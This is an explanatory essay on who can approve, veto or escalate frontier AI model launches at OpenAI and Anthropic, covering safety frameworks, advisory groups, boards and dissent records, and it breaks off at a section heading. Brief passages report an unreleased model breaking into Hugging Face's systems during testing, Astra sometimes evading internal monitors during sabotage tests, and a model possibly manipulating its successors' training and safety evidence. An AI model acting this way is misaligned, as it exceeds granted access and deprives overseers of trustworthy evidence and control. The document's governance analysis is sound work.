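# Who Can Stop an AI Model Launch: Vetoes, Escalation and Tie-Breaking in Safety Decisions

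## What a model launch decision involves

A launch decision is a company's decision whether to make an AI model it has built available to outsiders, or to put it to significant use internally. For most software, the main question is whether the product works. Launching a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, also raises the question of whether the model could help someone carry out a major cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or could do serious damage by acting on its own. Several developers, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google, have published policies for answering this question, known as safety frameworks. These cover the dangers the company tests for, the safeguards a dangerous model needs and, with varying clarity, who makes the final decision.

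It matters who makes the final decision because the evidence alone is rarely enough to settle whether a model is safe to launch. Competent people can disagree about the same test results, and the company still has to decide what to do.

### From the end of training to the system card

Imagine that a company has just trained a model called Heron. Its safety staff must first work out how much review it needs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also applies to agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) that substantially advance the frontier, even if OpenAI never releases them, and to older models whose conditions of use change significantly. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a new frontier model gets a full assessment before its first release outside the company. An updated version gets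 another only if someone judges that its abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier finding that the risk was acceptable. Heron is new, so it gets the full review.

The tests check whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards or extra review. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology, for instance, if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools of 2021 did. OpenAI's higher "Critical" thresholds require safeguards during development as well as before release.

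A model that refuses a dangerous question may still be able to answer it, so OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses. It runs this version at its highest settings and with the best supporting software available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI runs automated tests first, each with a score set in advance as a warning sign. Slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or probing by human experts, can follow. OpenAI treats the results of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since somebody may later find a better way to get the model to use its abilities.

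Suppose that Heron scores 68 on a biology test where the warning score is 70. The model is below the warning score, but a two-point margin is not very reassuring if 68 is a lower bound on its ability. The testers put the score, and anything that affects how to interpret it, into a capabilities report. Reviewers can then conclude that Heron has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for more research.

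Real reviews run into the same difficulty. OpenAI wrote in the system card for *ChatGPT agent*, which carries out tasks for its user, that it had no definitive evidence of the model reaching the High threshold in biology but had applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic judged its model Claude Opus 4.6 to be below one of its thresholds but conceded that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The burden of proof therefore matters a good deal. Anthropic's October 2024 rules, quoted in the LessWrong forum thread *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, required the capability report to make an affirmative case that the model was below the threshold. Under such a rule, doubt counts against release with the lighter safeguards.

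If the reviewers treat Heron as having crossed the threshold, they also need a safeguards report. This sets out each way the proposed release could lead to severe harm, the safeguard against it, the evidence that the safeguard works, the remaining risk and any notable gaps in the information. On misuse, the company might argue that the model refuses dangerous requests even when a malicious user disguises them (a jailbreak), or that monitoring catches offenders in time. On harmful action by the model itself, the company might argue that the model cannot carry out such a task alone, or that the surrounding system does not give it the means.

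A more ambitious approach is to write a safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes safety cases as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk", like those used in other safety-critical industries. Critics can point to the step in an argument that fails, which is harder to do with a list of measures. Google requires a safety case once a model reaches one of its critical thresholds. OpenAI calls them an aspiration, and doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

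Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Suppose a thousand people a month send Heron a disguised request for help with a weapon. The model refuses 95% of them, leaving 50, and monitors stop 80% of those, leaving 10. But this assumes monitors stop requests that got past the model as often as they stop requests in general. A clever disguise may get past both, and in the worst case all 50 requests get through. The risk also depends on how many of the senders could use the answer, which no test of the model can measure.

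When OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks, its *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Other safeguards had to deal with the 8.5% that the model did not refuse.

Reviewers may also compare the model with models already on the market. Google reasons that if another company's model is equally capable and has few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. That is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard. OpenAI allows itself a similar adjustment, but only if overall risk does not meaningfully increase, it publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards stay stronger than the other developer's.

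The go or no-go decision then follows. Reviewers can recommend release, ask for more tests or propose other terms, such as a smaller group of users. Whoever decides accepts the remaining risk on the company's behalf. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet new laws, OpenAI records why it considers the risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. Holding a model back also has drawbacks, including some for safety. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would also prevent some legitimate work on fixing security flaws.

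When the company releases Heron, it publishes a system card describing the model, the tests and the safeguards. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, for example, mentions that the company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, reviewed the results. For Astra, the company also published a short summary, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), on release day. OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its tests, their results and its reasons for releasing the model, with redactions where necessary. This commitment doesn't cover objections, so a member of the public can read a whole system card without learning whether anyone disagreed. Internally, the company documents the advisory group's decision and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary.

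### Public release, trusted testers and internal use

Public release gives a model to anyone who signs up or, if the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), to anyone who downloads them. Release to trusted testers gives it to selected outsiders, and internal deployment gives it to the company's own staff. One model may go through all three. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users due to follow within days. OpenAI kept the strongest cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

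Smaller releases can get a lighter review. Google may skip the full capability assessment for a small private release if the responsible body finds the remaining risk acceptable. This is reasonable because a few known users can do less harm than the general public, and the company can cut them off more easily. But it also lets outsiders use a model before anyone has finished testing it for dangerous abilities.

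A company also has reasons, though less obvious ones, to require approval before using its own model internally. Customers cannot misuse a model they cannot reach, but thieves can steal it, and it can cause harm without a malicious user. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A review that began only at launch would have come too late. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a slower danger, in which a model used heavily inside an AI company might have the opportunity to manipulate the training of its successors and the evidence people use to assess their safety. The next launch review would then rely on evidence that the previous model had tampered with.

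Google singles out high-risk internal deployments, such as using a model to automate AI research or to build the company's security infrastructure. Once a model reaches the thresholds for AI research or for evading human control, these uses need approval just as an outside release does. Reaching a misuse threshold does not trigger this requirement for internal use. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, which was then unreleased. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treated research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with their own protections.

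### The powers in play

A committee that "approves" a launch may hold one or more of several powers, which are easy to confuse.

| Power | What it is | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Launch decision | The choice to go ahead or not | A head teacher decides whether a school trip takes place |
| Veto | A power to stop a launch that nobody else in the same organisation can set aside | A joint bank account needs both signatures, and one partner declines to sign |
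| Reversal power | A power to undo a launch decision that someone else has already made | Head office tells a shop to withdraw a toy that the manager put on sale last week |
| Advisory recommendation | A judgement that the decision-maker receives but is free to reject | A surveyor advises a buyer against a house with a failing roof |
| Escalation path | The route by which an unresolved safety objection reaches people with more authority | A nurse who cannot persuade a junior doctor that a dose is wrong rings the consultant |
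| Tie-breaking authority | The person or rule that settles the matter when those who must decide disagree | A club committee splits four to four and the chair has the casting vote |
| Dissent record | A written account of who objected, why, and how the objection was settled | The minutes of a residents' meeting give one neighbour's reasons for opposing a new boiler, and the vote that settled it |

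An override is a decision to go ahead despite an objection from the person or body asked to assess safety. This is possible when the assessor can only advise, but not when it holds a veto. The power to reverse a launch is also weaker than a veto, because the harm may come before the reversal. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot take back the answers the model has already given or recall weights that strangers have copied. If no one at the end of an escalation path has the authority to break a tie, escalation only passes the disagreement to more senior people.

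### Authority on paper and in practice

Suppose Heron's company has a safety committee that can veto a launch. The launch is on Friday morning, and the committee receives a two-hundred-page safeguards report on Thursday evening. Its members can still say no, but they would have to stop a launch that the rest of the company has spent months preparing, without being able to say what is wrong with it. Most people in that position will let it through. For its veto to count in practice, the committee needs advance notice of the launch, the reports, enough time to read them and staff who can check them. It also helps if the person whose launch it might stop cannot dismiss its members.

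A rule can fail even earlier than this if it applies only above a certain level of ability and the company underestimates the model. The safeguard then stays off without anyone being overruled. OpenAI was not running monitoring on its model that broke into Hugging Face. Constantin relates chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since made the monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its more capable models, which requires roughly 20% more computing.

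Outsiders find it hard to judge how much time and staff reviewers have. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* (2025) mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of preparedness, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". That may be true of automated tests, but it does not show that the people weighing the results had enough time. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). The published framework cannot settle the dispute, because it assigns duties without specifying how many people carry them out.

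A safety group can also have more power in practice than the written rules give it. If the chief executive has never rejected its advice, the group has something close to a veto for as long as that habit lasts.

### Where the frameworks came from

The research organisation METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September of that year. OpenAI followed in December and Google in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and agreed to publish such policies; four more joined later. By December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one, and nine of the twelve policies included conditions for halting a release. The frameworks were at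 first voluntary. In 2025 California passed Senate Bill 53, which requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and the European Union issued a code of practice to accompany its AI Act. Companies keep revising their frameworks. Anthropic's policy reached its ninth version in July 2026, and a month later OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its own, most of which dated from 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

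Company frameworks differ in length and vocabulary, and they differ even more from the rules of a hospital ethics board, a medical device maker or a space agency. We can compare them all by asking who decides, who can block the decision, who settles disagreements, and what these people write down.

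## OpenAI: an advisory group, a chief executive and a board that can reverse

At OpenAI, the chief executive decides whether to launch a model, or picks someone else to decide. An internal panel of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), first makes a recommendation, and the board of directors can reverse the decision. OpenAI sets this out in the one-page Appendix B of its Preparedness Framework.

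The appendix belongs to version 2 of the framework, dated 15 April 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, but on 1 September it was still linking to the 2025 version. The delay is awkward because OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Astra reached that level in cybersecurity, and OpenAI released it on 3 September. Version 2 gives examples of safeguards for High models, but for Critical models it requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified a standard. OpenAI described the protections it considered necessary for Astra only two days before the launch, so outsiders had almost no time to examine the standard before the company applied it.

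### From the safeguards report to the decision

Suppose that Heron, the imaginary model, has crossed the High threshold in biology. Staff send the safeguards report to the SAG, which has three options. It can find the safeguards sufficient and recommend release. It can ask for more tests of whether they work. Or it can find them insufficient and recommend stronger safeguards or a different kind of release, perhaps one limited to vetted laboratories. None of these options is a flat recommendation against release. OpenAI also wants the group's recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still dealing with the risk. Much of the SAG's work is therefore to find terms on which a launch can go ahead.

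The SAG then sends its recommendation and reasons to what OpenAI calls its Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes the go or no-go decision and accepts any residual risk. Appendix B allows them to reject the SAG's advice.

It is less clear whether an override would be consistent with the rest of the framework. OpenAI also promises not to release a model at the High level until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Suppose the SAG finds that Heron's safeguards fall short and the chief executive releases the model anyway. OpenAI has arguably broken its promise, since the group responsible for assessing the safeguards found them insufficient. But the promise could still hold if the chief executive assessed the same evidence and reached a different conclusion. Appendix B supports this more lenient reading,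 because it gives the chief executive all final decisions. On that reading, however, OpenAI has only promised not to release a model that its chief executive considers too dangerous.

A more precise standard would help. The commentator ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called version 2 clearly better than its predecessor but underspecified, and complained that the sections on safeguards do not state a level of assurance. If the framework required, say, that monitors catch 99% of dangerous requests in testing, an employee could show that Heron had failed. It is much harder to show that safeguards do not "sufficiently" minimise a risk when the chief executive thinks they do.

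Other companies' launches can also affect the decision. Suppose a rival has released a model that is as capable as Heron in biology and has weak safeguards. The framework's marginal-risk clause lets OpenAI lower its own requirements in response, on the conditions described earlier, which include a public acknowledgement. OpenAI must also rigorously confirm the rival's release and share information supporting its claim that its own safeguards are better. However, the SAG also considers the risk from other companies' models in ordinary reviews, where those conditions don't apply. If the group accepts Heron's safeguards partly because the rival's model is already available, outsiders will learn this only if OpenAI says so in its published reasons for the launch.

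### Appointments, the chair and the "filibuster"

The SAG has the final say on some earlier questions. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the SAG decides. It also approves the threat models, which are accounts of how a particular ability could lead to severe harm. It can ask for slower and more expensive tests when a model may be close to the Critical level, and it can consult outside experts. The group therefore has a good deal of control over the evidence that reaches the chief executive, but not over what the chief executive does with it.

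Appendix B specifies that the SAG cannot "filibuster". Without this clause, the SAG could hold up a launch by asking for another round of tests each time one finished. The clause lets the chief executive decide without waiting.

The clause reasonably rules out endless delay, but it also lets the chief executive make decisions without the SAG's participation, even when the group has not been slow. Read literally, it permits a launch that the SAG never reviewed. Such a launch would be hard to reconcile with the rest of the framework, which has the SAG review every release it covers. But anyone who objected would have to argue that the clause doesn't mean what it says, even though OpenAI introduced it with the words "for the avoidance of doubt".

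The chief executive or their delegate also appoints the SAG's members and its chair. Members serve for a year and may be reappointed, which OpenAI says balances continuity with fresh perspectives. OpenAI expects the chair to rotate as well. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, and so can break ties.

The chair's authority extends beyond ties. Suppose the SAG has seven members, and five of them think Heron's safeguards are too weak, but the chair disagrees. As written, Appendix B allows the chair to have the group recommend release despite the majority's view. A conscientious chair would tell the chief executive about the split, but Appendix B doesn't require this. It contains no voting rule and no quorum (a minimum number of members who must take part), and it doesn't fix the size of the group. It also doesn't require the chief executive to explain a rejected recommendation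 to the SAG or notify the board of the rejection.

OpenAI has a fast track for responding to new dangers in an emergency. If someone finds a simple trick that defeats Heron's safeguards a week after its launch, OpenAI can ask the SAG to process a report on the problem urgently, and the chair should work with the chief executive on an immediate response. A chief executive would not need the fast track to hurry a launch, given the filibuster clause.

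The first version of the framework, a beta published in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023), divided power in much the same way. The chief executive or a delegate made the decisions by default, and the board could reverse them. The larger change is that the decision now depends more on judgement. Under the beta, OpenAI retested a model with its safeguards switched on, and could release it only if the remaining risk scored "medium" or lower. In Version 2, OpenAI abandoned that method as flawed and dropped the "low" and "medium" levels. Reviewers now assess each safeguard separately and form an overall view. This is probably better science, since refusals in a test may not hold up against a determined attacker, but it leaves dissenters without a score to point to.

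Version 2 also removed persuasion from the dangers the framework tracks. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found OpenAI's reasons unconvincing. He noted that version 1 had a Critical threshold for a model persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act on a belief that ran against their own interests. OpenAI replaced that threshold with usage policies and investigations of misuse. Staff who think a new model is dangerously persuasive can still object, but they can no longer argue that it has crossed a threshold in the framework.

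Microsoft and OpenAI also set up a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) to approve releases of OpenAI's most capable models. It has no role in Appendix B.

### The Safety and Security Committee

Appendix B allows the board to reverse the chief executive's decision or order a different course of action. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review decisions and require reports from the chief executive, so it is the part of the board most likely to notice a problem.

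OpenAI founded the committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Its members included chief executive Sam Altman, the company's chief scientist and its heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment and security, so much of the committee was reviewing its own work. Altman left the committee that September, when OpenAI reconstituted it as an independent oversight committee of four directors, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel.

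In September 2026 another AI researcher, Paul Christiano, joined the committee. He had worked at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center and advised the US government on AI standards, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026).

OpenAI has described the power of its Safety and Security Committee in different ways. In 2024 it wrote that the committee, "along with the full board", would have authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. Under the 2025 framework, the committee can review a decision, but only the board can reverse it. Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter spoke of an ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met".

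These descriptions could lead to different outcomes. If the committee can delay Heron on its own, three or four people can hold the model back until they are satisfied. If it can only request a delay, somebody else has to agree. If the full board must act, the committee has to persuade the other directors. Altman was a director when the committee was founded, and Appendix B has no rule that a chief executive must sit out a vote on reversing their own decision.

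A reorganisation in October 2025 strengthened the committee's position. OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, controlled by its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the change, on terms that kept the SSC within the nonprofit. The terms recognise the committee's power to require safeguards and to halt a release, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. They also require the business's directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, on safety and security matters. Kolter told reporters that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The OpenAI Foundation says the SSC's remit covers all of OpenAI, including the business.

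The SSC therefore comes closer to having a veto than any other body inside OpenAI. The chief executive could not properly release a model that the committee had halted. It is uncertain whether the rest of the Foundation's board could reverse the halt, since a board can ordinarily overrule its own committees and Appendix B does not address whether this one can.

The committee also has to hear about a launch in time. Suppose the chief executive approves Heron on Monday for release on Thursday. If the SSC learns of a serious objection on Tuesday, it can stop the launch, but by Friday people are already using the model. Appendix B sets no waiting period between the decision and the release, and gives the committee "visibility into processes" without promising notice of each decision. OpenAI did commit in 2024 to briefing the SSC on safety tests for major releases, and the committee reviewed the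 test results for the model o1 that year. Company leaders give these briefings, but the committee also has regular contact with safety and security staff, which gives it some chance of hearing about an objection the leaders left out.

The SSC is not publicly known to have delayed a launch, and Kolter declined to say whether it ever had, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. OpenAI itself has delayed models. In August 2026 it told Axios that it would slow development of Astra until the right safeguards were in place (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's posts about the delay and the safety overview that accompanied the launch describe what "we" concluded and name neither the SAG nor the SSC. In late September OpenAI held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of concerns from its own researchers. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems,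 said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

These delays are good evidence that safety concerns can hold up a launch at OpenAI. They are weaker evidence about the board's power, because we would expect the same delays if the chief executive agreed with the researchers. To test Appendix B, we would need a case in which the chief executive wanted to go ahead.

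### The Frontier Governance Framework and the Irish board

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its obligations under California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI's announcement (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for details on launch governance, so the same people still make the decision.

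The newer Frontier Governance Framework does cover smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Frontier Governance Framework includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If Heron might help someone kill two hundred people, an objector has a much better argument under the newer document.

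It also brings back a version of the persuasion risk, now called harmful manipulation. OpenAI considers this risk easier to control by monitoring a model after release than by testing it beforehand, and describes its approach as exploratory. Someone objecting to a launch would therefore have few test results to cite.

Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risk is unacceptable unless it adds measures that reduce the risk sufficiently. The SAG's recommendations inform the company's written justification for accepting the remaining risk. This partly fills a gap in Appendix B, because the company would still need a written case for the launch if the chief executive overrode the SAG. But the written case would not have to address each of the SAG's objections, or even record the override.

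A separate company, OpenAI Ireland Limited, provides OpenAI's most capable models in the European Union and is responsible for complying with the code of practice there. Its board of directors oversees systemic risk (the EU's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models) for EU purposes. If the chief executive approved Heron for release worldwide and the Irish directors considered the risk unacceptable, the directors would have a strong reason to refuse, because their company is responsible for the model in Europe. However, the framework does not expressly allow them to hold back a European release, and it contains no procedure for settling a dispute between them and the chief executive.

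Both the Irish board and the SSC see material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, and OpenAI publishes the changes, with reasons, within 30 days. For the Preparedness Framework, the SAG reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive decides, as with a launch. The chief executive can therefore relax a rule as well as decide whether a model satisfies it. In 2024 OpenAI said that the SSC would approve an integrated safety framework with clear criteria for launches, but Appendix B does not require the committee to approve changes.

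### How an employee can object

An engineer who believes that the tests on Heron missed a dangerous ability can ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation. OpenAI makes these summaries available to employees, with some limits for highly sensitive information. This access is useful because an employee who learns that the SAG recommended stronger safeguards, and then sees Heron launch without them, can work out that the SAG was overridden.

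The formal channel for an objection is OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy. Under the Preparedness Framework, any employee can use it to report a possible violation of the framework or a concern about how the company is implementing it. OpenAI promises to track reports, investigate them appropriately and take proportionate corrective action if they prove correct. The framework does not set a deadline for an answer, guarantee that the SSC will hear of the complaint or require the launch to wait for the investigation.

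This procedure works best when someone has broken a rule, for example by skipping a required test. The engineer's objection is harder to handle. If the testers ran every required test, the SAG reviewed the results and the chief executive accepted the risk, an investigator could conclude that everyone had followed the framework, even if the engineer was right about the danger. OpenAI staff can also escalate safety incidents through another channel for triage and investigation, but a worry about a model that has not yet launched may not count as an incident.

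Employees also need to believe that they can object safely. In October 2026 three dismissed safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, addressed a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the SSC, the SAG and another advisory council. They said that until their dismissal staff had been able to raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and that the way OpenAI handled the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to do so. They wrote that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". The letter gives only their side. The disputed matters include contacts with outside organisations, a leak to the press and access to an executive's email, and none is a formal objection to a launch. Even so, the dismissals could seriously affect other staff whether or not OpenAI had good grounds, because an engineer who is unsure what led to a colleague's dismissal has a reason to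 keep quiet about Heron.

The written record of a launch is fairly full on the evidence and thin on disagreement.

| Record | Who can see it inside OpenAI | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Test results and safeguards | The SAG in full; employees can request a summary of test results | The scope of testing, results and, above the High threshold, information on safeguards, with redactions |
| The SAG's recommendation and reasons | The chief executive; the SSC on request; employees can request a summary of the recommendation | No commitment to publish |
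| Reasons for the launch | The SSC can require a report | OpenAI's reasoning for the decision, with redactions |
| A split within the SAG | No duty to record it | No commitment to publish |
| A concern from an employee | OpenAI tracks it | No commitment to publish |
| The SSC's deliberations | Confidential | Nothing on whether it has halted a launch |

OpenAI's safety overview for Astra illustrates the pattern. The company disclosed that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these unwelcome findings, but readers of the overview cannot tell who decided that the risk was acceptable, or whether anyone in the SAG disagreed.

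### One decider, with advisers of their own choosing

The main argument for OpenAI's design is that one identifiable person is responsible, so the board knows whom to question if a launch goes badly. Members of a committee could blame each other. The design also avoids deadlock. If every member of the SAG had a veto, one cautious member could block a model that everyone else considered safe, and delay carries safety risks too.

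A single chain of command can also act quickly when danger arises. OpenAI announced its August 2026 pause in internal work on Astra within a day of concluding that the model might have Critical cyber abilities. A committee that needed a quorum and a vote might have taken longer.

The main argument against the design is that the chief executive chooses the advisers. Suppose a member of the SAG opposes Heron's release in March, and their term ends in June. The chief executive, whose launch they tried to stop, then decides whether they stay. Even if the chief executive never punishes anyone, a member may soften an objection to stay in the group, where they can do some good. A chief executive may also, in good faith, appoint people whose judgement they trust, and these will tend to be people who see risk as they do. In either case, the SAG will appear to agree with the chief executive, but its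 recommendation will be less useful as a check.

Defenders can reply that the SSC exists for this reason, since its members are directors whose places on it don't depend on an annual decision by the chief executive. But the committee can help only if it hears about disagreements, and the people best placed to report them are company leaders and SAG members whom the chief executive appointed. The appeal to accountability has a similar weakness, because a single decider is accountable only to people who can find out what they decided and what advice they rejected. The SSC can find this out if it asks the right questions, but the public mostly can't.

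OpenAI could fix much of this without giving the SAG a veto. It could require the chief executive to send the SSC a short written explanation of any override before the launch, along with the views of any SAG members who disagreed with the chair. The chief executive would still decide, and launches that everyone agreed on would not be delayed. OpenAI could also let the SSC appoint the SAG's chair, so that at least one adviser would not depend on the chief executive for the position.

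Publishing the number of overrides each year would also help outsiders, without revealing anything sensitive about any model. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Nobody outside OpenAI can currently verify whether its chief executive has ever rejected the SAG's advice.

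## Anthropic: two approving officers, a board and a trust

Two people at Anthropic approve the company's assessment of its models' risks and the launch plans that follow from it: the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member in charge of carrying out the company's safety framework. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, usually hear about the decision afterwards. In one kind of case, both the board and the trust must also approve it.

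These rules come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group advises and the chief executive decides. Anthropic's RSO is one of the deciders, so a "no" from the RSO should carry more weight, though how much more depends partly on questions the policy leaves open.

### How a Risk Report gets approved

The main document is the Risk Report, in which Anthropic describes how dangerous its models are, what safeguards they have, and whether their benefits justify the remaining risk. Suppose Heron, the imaginary model, belongs to Anthropic. The company's experts assess Heron and draft the report. Other staff then criticise the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.

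The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the RSO, who make the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and about any development or deployment plans that depend on it. The policy sets no maximum level of risk. The two officers can approve a report that describes a serious risk if they think the benefits outweigh it, but Anthropic has to explain that reasoning in the report.

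Once they have approved it, they must promptly send the board and the LTBT their decision, the report and the internal feedback. This helps dissenters. If a staff biologist writes that the tests on Heron missed a plausible route to a weapon, the directors and trustees will receive that criticism with the report. OpenAI's chief executive, by contrast, has no duty to tell the board that the SAG objected. But Anthropic's officers don't have to answer the biologist, and the company doesn't commit to publishing the feedback.

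### When the argument depends on other developers

The board and the trust have a larger role when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, meaning the risk that its models add to what other developers' models already create. Suppose that Heron would create a 3% chance of a catastrophe over the next year if it were the only model of its kind. Rivals' models already create a 4% chance, and most people who might misuse Heron could use one of those instead, so releasing Heron raises the total only to 4.2%. That increase of 0.2 percentage points looks much easier to defend than the 3% risk Heron would create alone.

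If that comparison plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the LTBT must each explicitly approve the Risk Report. If the trustees refuse, Anthropic cannot release Heron based on that report without breaking its policy, even if Amodei, the RSO and the board all want to go ahead. If the case rested on Heron's safeguards instead, the trustees would only be told about the decision.

| Who | Ordinary Risk Report | When marginal risk plays a major role |
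|---|---|---|
| Internal experts | Write the draft | Write the draft, including a comparison with competitors |
| Other staff | Criticise the draft | Criticise the draft |
| Chief executive and RSO | Must approve | Must approve |
| Board | Receives the decision, report and feedback | Must approve |
| LTBT | Receives the decision, report and feedback | Must approve |

The extra approvals make sense because a company can nearly always point to a careless competitor, and its executives have commercial reasons to find the comparison persuasive. The approvals let people with less to gain check the argument. OpenAI's marginal-risk clause requires a public acknowledgement but no additional approval.

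However, somebody has to decide whether the comparison played a major role, and the RSO makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy. Officers who wanted to avoid two more votes could build the report around Heron's safeguards and mention competitors only in support. The directors and trustees might notice. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and relies even partly on marginal risk, the report must cover how competitors' models compare, how this affected the assessment, the expected benefits of going ahead, and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. A trustee could read this and argue that the comparison had played a major role, but the officers would already have approved the report.

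The trustees' refusal is also not quite a veto. Their right to approve comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the board can amend after consulting the trust, even without its consent. If the chief executive and the RSO proposed it, the board could remove the requirement for the trust's approval and then release Heron. This would be a drastic step, because Anthropic would have to publish the change by the day it took effect, and the trust could retaliate by replacing directors.

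### Launches between Risk Reports

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each model, so the officers may approve a report months before or after a particular launch.

Suppose Anthropic launches Heron on 10 February and publishes a Risk Report on 1 March. The report describes the company's models as of a "coverage date", which can be up to 30 days before publication. If the coverage date is 30 January, the report can leave Heron out. The next report might not appear until 1 September, almost seven months after the launch.

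If Anthropic decides that Heron is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of Heron's risks at release. The RSO must also approve "relevant" deployment decisions. But the policy sets out the steps described above, including staff criticism, notice to the board and the trust, and their approval in marginal-risk cases, for Risk Reports and not for this separate analysis. If Heron's launch in February depended on a comparison with competitors, one could argue either that the board and the trust had to approve it first, or that they didn't because there was no new Risk Report to approve.

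A good argument for reports on a fixed schedule is that the danger from a company's models depends partly on how it uses them together, and staff can examine that more thoroughly without a launch date to meet. This is one reason Anthropic aims to hold Risk Reports to a higher standard than system cards. The schedule is less suitable for stopping a launch, since the directors and trustees may not read the full assessment until people have been using the model for months.

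Internal use can also begin between reports. If Anthropic finds that a model in internal use could pose risks, from sabotage or from automating AI research, that significantly exceed those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The next Risk Report must explain how the company decided to use that model and whether the decision still looks reasonable, a review that could expose a mistake but comes too late to prevent it.

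### If the two officers disagree

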